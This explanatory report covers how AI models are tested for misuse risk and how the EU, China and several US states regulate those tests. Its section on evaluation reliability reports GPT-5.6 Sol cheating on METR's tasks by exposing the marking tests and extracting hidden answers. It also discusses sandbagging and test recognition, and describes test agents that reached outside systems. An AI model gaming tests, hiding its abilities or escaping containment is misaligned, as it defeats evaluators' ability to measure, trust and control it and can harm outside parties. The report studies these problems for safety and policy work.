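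They suggested naming some models that were clearly included, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some that were not, such as models that handle only images. Developers of less capable models could then do less. The second draft kept the old definition and added no such list, although the Institute said that developers should act in proportion to the risk.

Another of the GovAI researchers' proposals may have had more influence. They argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model. They proposed that companies instead set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which they can measure more reliably, and require adequate safeguards once a model crosses them. In the second draft, the Institute similarly asks developers to match safeguards to capabilities, but it does not specify any thresholds.

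In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), the privacy group EPIC asked NIST to treat misuse as an extension of ordinary AI risks rather than as a separate subject, partly because attackers can exploit a model's biases or extract personal data from it. These examples show that the subjects overlap, but they are mostly about attacks on a model and are less relevant to a user who asks a working assistant to attack a hospital. The Institute kept bias outside the guidelines and referred readers to other NIST documents. CDT accepted this because one document could not practically cover every risk.

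In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), published by the technology think tank ITIF, the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The distinction matters for testing because a developer can prepare specific tests for a danger it foresees but may learn about others only from how people use the product. The Center also asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents.

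The sharpest disagreement was about how to respond to immature science. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for carrying it out. SIIA feared that companies would be legally required to do things nobody knew how to do, because lawmakers had already begun to write NIST's voluntary advice into statutes, as in Colorado's AI law. It was especially concerned about developers of open models, who have less control over what users do.

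The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on dangers from advanced AI, agreed in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that the tests were uncertain but drew almost the opposite conclusion. It warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security and argued that uncertainty often calls for more caution. It asked for definite "red lines" in AI development, outside review of risk thresholds, and procedures for quickly withdrawing a dangerous model. It also wanted future guidance to cover accidents and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

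It is unfair to penalise a company for failing to produce a measurement that no one can make, but it is reckless to treat the lack of a measurement as evidence of safety. In the second draft, the Institute acknowledged that developers may be unable to achieve some objectives fully with current science, and presented the practices in those cases as ways to make progress. It added no red lines and still excluded accidents.

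### Did NIST finish the guidelines?

NIST appears never to have published a final version of AI 800-1. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the guidelines as a draft in an update dated March 2026, and called them an active project as of August 2025.

Developers can use NIST's draft as easily as a final document, but a lawmaker or customer who wants to require misuse testing has no finished NIST text to cite. DualChem is not a substitute for a finished text, because a company that gets a poor result on it still needs guidance on what to do next.

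## How far can the results be trusted?

A developer may conclude from tests that its coding assistant would be little help to someone attacking a hospital. Anyone relying on that conclusion needs to know how closely the tests resembled a real attack and what they could have missed. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven challenges in managing misuse risk, which fall roughly into problems of prediction, realism and expertise.

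Misuse is hard to predict because foundation models are general-purpose. People will use them in ways the developer never considered and so couldn't test for. The developer also can't reliably infer a new model's dangerous abilities from its size or training.

Most of the challenges concern realism. An attack usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A company may lack the time, resources or specialist skills of the attackers it is trying to imitate. The most realistic tests may also be dangerous or unethical. A company can't let an assistant try to shut down a real hospital, for example. Success on one task may be poor evidence of success on a similar one. Safeguards are especially hard to test, because there are few ways to judge whether they would work in real conditions.

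Lack of expertise is a problem mainly in evaluations of chemical and biological weapons misuse, where a company may have nobody who can design a good test or recognise a dangerous answer.

The Institute published this list in January 2025. Larger studies since then show how much these problems matter in practice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of biological uplift in a real laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

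The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off, so blocked exchanges could not make the models seem less capable than they were.

For eight weeks, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The study used a standard laboratory virus that does not cause disease.

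Four people in the language-model group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, one or two more in either group would have noticeably changed the comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

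The language-model group did, however, do better in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes the possibility that access made no difference or even reduced success, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

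The study also tracked how far people got before failing. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. This kind of help would not show up in a count of who finished.

### Why the trial does not prove safety

The trial was too small to compare the groups reliably at the low success rates it produced. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. They later calculated that, with success this rare, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

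The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. They were easier in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the language-model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

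Even so, the trial was informative. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. One of the people who ran the trial reports in a post for the research group METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Leading models were already outscoring biology experts on written tests, and a developer that had relied on those scores alone would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a beginner in the laboratory.

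### Do the results apply to newer models?

The trial used only models available by August 2025. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, but researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the 2025 records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans asked in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* whether participants failed because they were clumsy in the laboratory or because the models gave them bad advice.

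Rodriguez and colleagues focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA to assemble, a step that needs no manual skill. The original study counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct pieces. But many had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29, so hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

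The 41 per cent figure may be too optimistic. People who chose the right pieces may have been more capable in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. But they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and newer models handle badly written questions better. These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, though they do not show how much more.

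In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio article, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a language model, a much better result than Hong and colleagues had expected.

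Repeating the trial for every new model would be hard. According to the organiser's post for METR, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run before each release. This could work for a hosted model, because the company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

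### A simulated attack on a company network

The evidence on cyberattacks is more alarming, partly because a model can carry out the whole task without a person doing laboratory work. The main source is a set of reports from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, beginning with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. The testers told Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to attack a "cyber range", a simulated network built for practice. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the testers estimated it would take human experts 20 hours.

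The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, luck alone could easily explain a rise from three successes to six. But the newer version also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before, so the improvement is probably real. The newer version kept the same model name, so a developer that tests one version and releases a later one may be relying on results that no longer apply.

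The second range also shows how easily people can misread a failure. It simulates an attack on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. When the April version failed, the AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. About a month later, the newer version completed the range.

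Unlike a real hospital's network, these ranges had no security staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software. The model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a criminal would first have to obtain. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The result is more worrying for the hospitals that have old systems and few security staff than it is for a bank.

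People can also agree on the scores and disagree about the danger. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. Marginal risk is again hard to judge here, since each model may seem to add little once the other exists.

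### Weak elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. In its shorter cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and simple supporting software. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It uses the token limit to compare old and new models, because without it the newest ones succeed too often for the tasks to measure them.

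Limiting tokens is a sensible way to track progress, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release, because an attacker can pay for more. In the simulated network attacks, the testers allowed 100 million tokens and expected that models would have done still better with more. A developer can also run out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the shorter set on every attempt, even with the token limit, so the result doesn't show how much harder a task it could manage.

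A developer that reports a low score should also report how much computation it used, what tools the model had, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was still rising, the score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It could deliberately do badly on a test of hacking skill, which researchers call "sandbagging". Or it could refuse a red team's requests but later help a criminal whose requests look more like ordinary work. Either would make the model seem safer than it is.

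There is some evidence that models recognise tests, but much less on how far this distorts measurements of misuse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the model was hiding its abilities. METR also caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, and a model trying to appear weak would be unlikely to cheat for a higher score.

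METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret. A model's written reasoning can help if the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look good, and OpenAI let METR read it. But METR says that testers can't determine from an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether models are learning to evade monitoring. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

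### Cheating and the choice of score

The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR was measuring autonomy (how long and difficult a piece of software work the model could do by itself), not misuse. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time, called its "50% time horizon".

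GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found ways around the tasks. In one case it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and the estimate changed enormously:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
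|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement may well be right, but METR could not have reached it from the test alone.

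Cheating would be even harder to score in a test of hacking. Suppose that in a capture-the-flag exercise the coding assistant breaks into the program that marks its answers instead of the practice system. It has failed the exercise, but it has also found and exploited a weakness that the testers did not know about, which is the kind of skill they wanted to measure. Counting the attempt as a failure would understate the danger, and counting it as a success would suggest that the assistant can break into the practice system, which it hasn't done. It would be better to report the total under each way of counting and have a person review what happened.

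The laboratory trial involved similar choices. Rodriguez and colleagues counted the materials participants used instead of those they requested, which changed where participants appeared to fail. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in producing a virus after the trial had ended, but before they knew which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the threshold to favour one group. Developers that test their own models rarely face such strict conditions, and they have a commercial interest in the results.

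Readers also see only what a tester is allowed to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says OpenAI reviewed the report for confidential information and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

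### The danger of the tests themselves

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Some of these systems belonged to organisations not involved in the tests, so an evaluation meant to protect outsiders can also harm them.

This risk is difficult to remove because good misuse testing involves many of the conditions that make an escape more likely. Testers reduce the model's safeguards, give it hacking tools, tell it to attack something and let it work for a long time. If they hold back on any of these, they may underestimate what it can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for bugs in METR's tests shows how an agent can try to exploit the test environment itself. If such a bug leads to the open internet, the agent may end up in somebody else's network.

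A legal duty to test would mean more of these tests, some of them at companies with little experience of containing agents. That would add risk, but how much depends on the test. Asking a model 600 chemistry questions carries almost no risk of a containment failure, while letting an agent attack a network for days carries considerable risk. Dropping the tests would not remove the danger, because companies also run capable agents during training and everyday work. The October 2026 incident practices advise companies on containment, and it would make little sense to require the more dangerous tests without also requiring something similar.

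### What can a developer claim?

A developer can be most confident when claiming that its model has a dangerous capability. A few clear successes are enough, as long as someone checks how the model achieved them. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can take over a simulated network of that kind. But the claim has to stay close to what was tested. The result is good evidence that the model can take over an undefended network once inside, but a claim that it can shut down a hospital would need evidence about the hospital's defences.

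It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. Concluding that a capability is absent is reasonable for a weak model that fails easy tasks even when skilled testers give it good tools and plenty of computation. That conclusion has become much harder to support for the leading models, because most biology benchmarks can no longer rule out a danger. It also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

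A developer of a leading model can sometimes make a more limited claim, that the uplift is unlikely to exceed a certain size. Hong and colleagues could say that mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Whether an uplift of that size is acceptable depends on how much harm would follow, which the trial could not measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are roughly right, the 2025 result is mildly reassuring about 2025 models, but nobody has a way to check their opinion about such a rare event.

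The evidence is weakest for claims that safeguards are sufficient. The laboratory trial can't show whether they are, because the researchers used models with the safety classifiers off. The simulated network attacks measured how well a model attacks, not whether it would refuse. A red team can prove that the coding assistant's safeguards can fail by getting past them, but an unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that they will hold against other attackers.

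## Which laws already require evaluation before release?

The EU and China already require developers to test some AI models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how the largest developers handle catastrophic risks. All five regimes involve some kind of assessment, but their requirements differ. A law may require a company to test its model, publish a description of how it tests, report its results, or let an outsider check its work. A company that only has to publish a testing policy can comply by publishing one that commits it to very little.

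### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes the most direct evaluation duty. It applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU, including those based elsewhere. According to the compliance guide *GPAI models*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Executive Order 14110. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

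Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these risks to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety or public security on a scale that significantly affects the EU market. A coding assistant that many criminals could use against hospitals would probably pose such a risk.

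The EU's "state of the art" requirement partly addresses the complaint from SIIA, the software trade association, that companies might have to do things nobody knows how to do. Companies must use the best methods that exist, so they do not break the law merely because uplift is hard to measure. But the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. Testers now have simulated networks on which a model can attempt a 32-step attack, so a company that relies on multiple-choice questions about hacking would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

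Article 55 does not specify when the testing must happen. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties, call for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market.

A model can count as being on the market before its public release. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this happens when a company builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A company whose engineers use an unreleased coding assistant every day might therefore already have to evaluate it.

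Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Law firm Hogan Lovells' overview, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), lists this duty separately from model evaluation. A company could make its model's weights impossible to steal and still break the law by failing to test what customers could do with the model. Because EU lawmakers imposed both duties on the same company, they did not have to decide whether misuse is a software security problem.

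### What the code of practice adds

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, but this did not exempt it from Article 55.

The code's safety and security chapter turns the short text of Article 55 into a procedure. Signatories assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

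- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Testers can use question sets, practical tasks, red teaming, uplift studies and other methods. They should try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

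Before release, the company compares the results with limits it has set and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model that includes the results and explains why it is going ahead. The code allows a short delay in sending the full report if the company sends an interim one.

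For the coding assistant, this would mean testing how well it attacks networks, having outsiders test it too, and explaining to a regulator why it was safe to release. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, recommend much of the same work. The code is firmer about using outside evaluators and withholding models with unacceptable risks, but both let each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

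The code, like the Act, covers security in a separate part. Signatories commit to protecting their model weights from theft as well as to evaluating their models, and meeting one commitment does not satisfy the other.

### What follows from a bad result in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no score at which a model fails. A company that gets a worrying result must reduce the risk. If it does too little, the Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

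The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained enforcement powers a year later and can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

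These powers are only a few months old, so it is unclear how poor an evaluation would have to be before the Commission acted. The Commission would have an easy case against a company that ran no tests, but one that ran weak tests could dispute what the state of the art was at the time and point to plenty of disagreement among testers.

### China's tests for public services

China's evaluation requirement applies to services more than to models. The binding 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. In practice, companies do this before launch. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model only for its own use.

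The detailed rules are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and contains rules for training data, models and services, then methods for checking them. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped to draft it.

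A catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the standard as "Recommended", so it does not have the force of the Interim Measures. It matters in practice because it is meant to support the binding assessment. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft of the requirements played the same role by giving companies "more specific and practical" instructions for following the Measures.

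The tests of a model's answers are unusually precise:

| What testers check | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
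| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Only the 90 per cent rate is in the main text, as something a company "shall" achieve. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. Companies should update the question banks at least once a month, and they need a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update.

The check for needless refusals is a sensible addition, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing nearly everything. The check's questions cover China's political system, history and culture, as well as subjects such as gender and health.

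The training data must also pass checks. A company must not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the reference methods, people check at least 4,000 training items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

The document also requires companies to take ordinary security measures. They must audit their code for vulnerabilities, check the model for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection attacks and separate training systems from those that run the service. NIST's AI profile has similar advice. China's standard therefore shows that one security document can contain both protections for a model and required tests of its output.

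Chinese makes this combination easier because the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' English title uses "security". The Georgetown University researchers who translated the standard chose "safety" in most places because they thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

### Do the Chinese tests measure dangerous capabilities?

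The standard requires little testing for misuse. Its 31 risks include calls to overthrow the state, separatism, obscenity, nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None explicitly covers weapons or cyberattacks. A tester could include a question about bomb-making under "promotion of terrorism or extremism", or one about attacking a hospital under endangering other people's health, but the standard does not require either.

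Even with such questions, the test would show whether the assistant gave an unacceptable answer, not how well it could attack a network. The reference methods do not include giving the model hacking tools, comparing people who have the model with people who do not, or removing its refusals to test its underlying capabilities. A very capable assistant would therefore pass if it refused every question in the bank.

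The averages could also hide a serious weakness. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of 17 risks. A model that answered all 20 questions about terrorism but correctly refused the other 480 would still have refused 96 per cent, above the required 95 per cent. A random sample of 300 would usually give a similar figure. An overall pass rate may be reasonable for offensive language, but it is a poor way to test for severe harms.

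The standard is clearer than the EU's rules about what happens when a model fails. If the model misses any required result in a test, the assessor must record it as non-compliant, and the company must correct the problem if it wants regulators to accept its filing. It is unclear whether officials apply the stricter provisions consistently, and the Georgetown researchers questioned how enforceable they were, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

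An inspector can check compliance with China's rules fairly easily because the tests are scored by counting acceptable answers. A similar rule on uplift, the extra help a model gives attackers, would be harder to write because testers would first have to agree on which attackers to consider, what baseline to compare them with and how much extra help matters.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

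In the United States, federal testing arrangements are voluntary, and the binding rules come from states. California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a group of experts to design a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

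The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. The main difference for testing is that SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts thought only a few models were above the threshold, though it expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, although US government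 tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

### What SB 53 makes a developer do

California requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include assessing whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, using the results to decide whether to release it, using outside assessors, and protecting unreleased weights. The framework therefore covers both misuse assessment and cybersecurity, as separate items.

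The law requires a company to publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but it does not prescribe a test, so the company could choose a short set of questions over an uplift trial. The company must then follow its framework. For example, skipping an exercise in which penetration testers use its coding assistant against a practice network would break the law only if the framework promised that exercise.

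The more precisely a company's framework describes its tests, the more the attorney general can enforce, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Public criticism may push companies to be more specific, since anyone can read a framework and compare it with a competitor's.

Before or when releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

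The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A poor test result does not by itself stop a release. The company has to disclose a summary of the result and follow its framework's rules for such results. If it fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements or breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue, each penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

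### Which misuse counts as catastrophic?

All these assessments concern "catastrophic risk", which California defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

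For weapons, SB 53 covers a person who deliberately misuses a model. It is less likely to cover the hospital attack, because most break-ins would fall below the threshold for deaths or damage, and a criminal who directs the coding assistant through each stage is arguably supervising it. The law could therefore apply when an agent attacks a hospital by itself but not when it helps a person do the same. To find out whether its model helps with ordinary cybercrime, a developer would have to do more than the law requires.

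The definition handles marginal risk better. It excludes information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company cannot dismiss its model's advice on weapons merely because a rival's model gives the same advice.

### Can California check the claims?

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), examines how the state should implement SB 53, which had been in force for most of a year when the report appeared in November 2026. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. They defend this as a response to uncertainty, since detailed rules may not work if lawmakers set them too early, but serious harm may come first if lawmakers wait for certainty. A disclosure law can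 at least produce evidence for later rules.

Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess, and that several choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. People who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so it reflects knowledge of both industry and government, though some of its contributors now have a stake in the outcome.

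SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives risk summaries, but the law gives it no express power to test a model or inspect a company's evaluations. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but must first learn that it is false, perhaps from one of the employees the law protects when they report a danger.

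The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection soon after the law passed, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group warned that without strong third-party verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious" cases. It cited the state's expert report, which used the history of tobacco companies to argue that transparency alone was not enough.

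According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of California's law required annual third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give enough qualified auditors time to enter the field. The final law doesn't include the audits. Legislators took up auditing separately in 2026, with AB 1405 on AI auditors and SB 813 on independent verification.

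### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement has no such prohibition and follows California's law closely.

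The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definitions and thresholds, and requires the same kind of framework and the same summaries at release. It changes the wording to require large developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, which may give officials a better argument against a vague framework.

New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement with the office and help pay its costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer could file it without having tested anything. The office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information about tests without passing another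 law.

Under New York's law, companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

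### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, with similar definitions and thresholds. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summary lists the familiar duties to publish a framework and, before deploying a new model, to issue a transparency report that includes summaries of risk assessments. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment, so outsiders can test a model before the company has to publish the report.

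Illinois's law adds an annual audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to make frontier developers hire an independent third party to check their compliance. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

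Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's guide, says the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the same two offices receive incident reports. Summaries of risks from internal use go to the emergency management agency.

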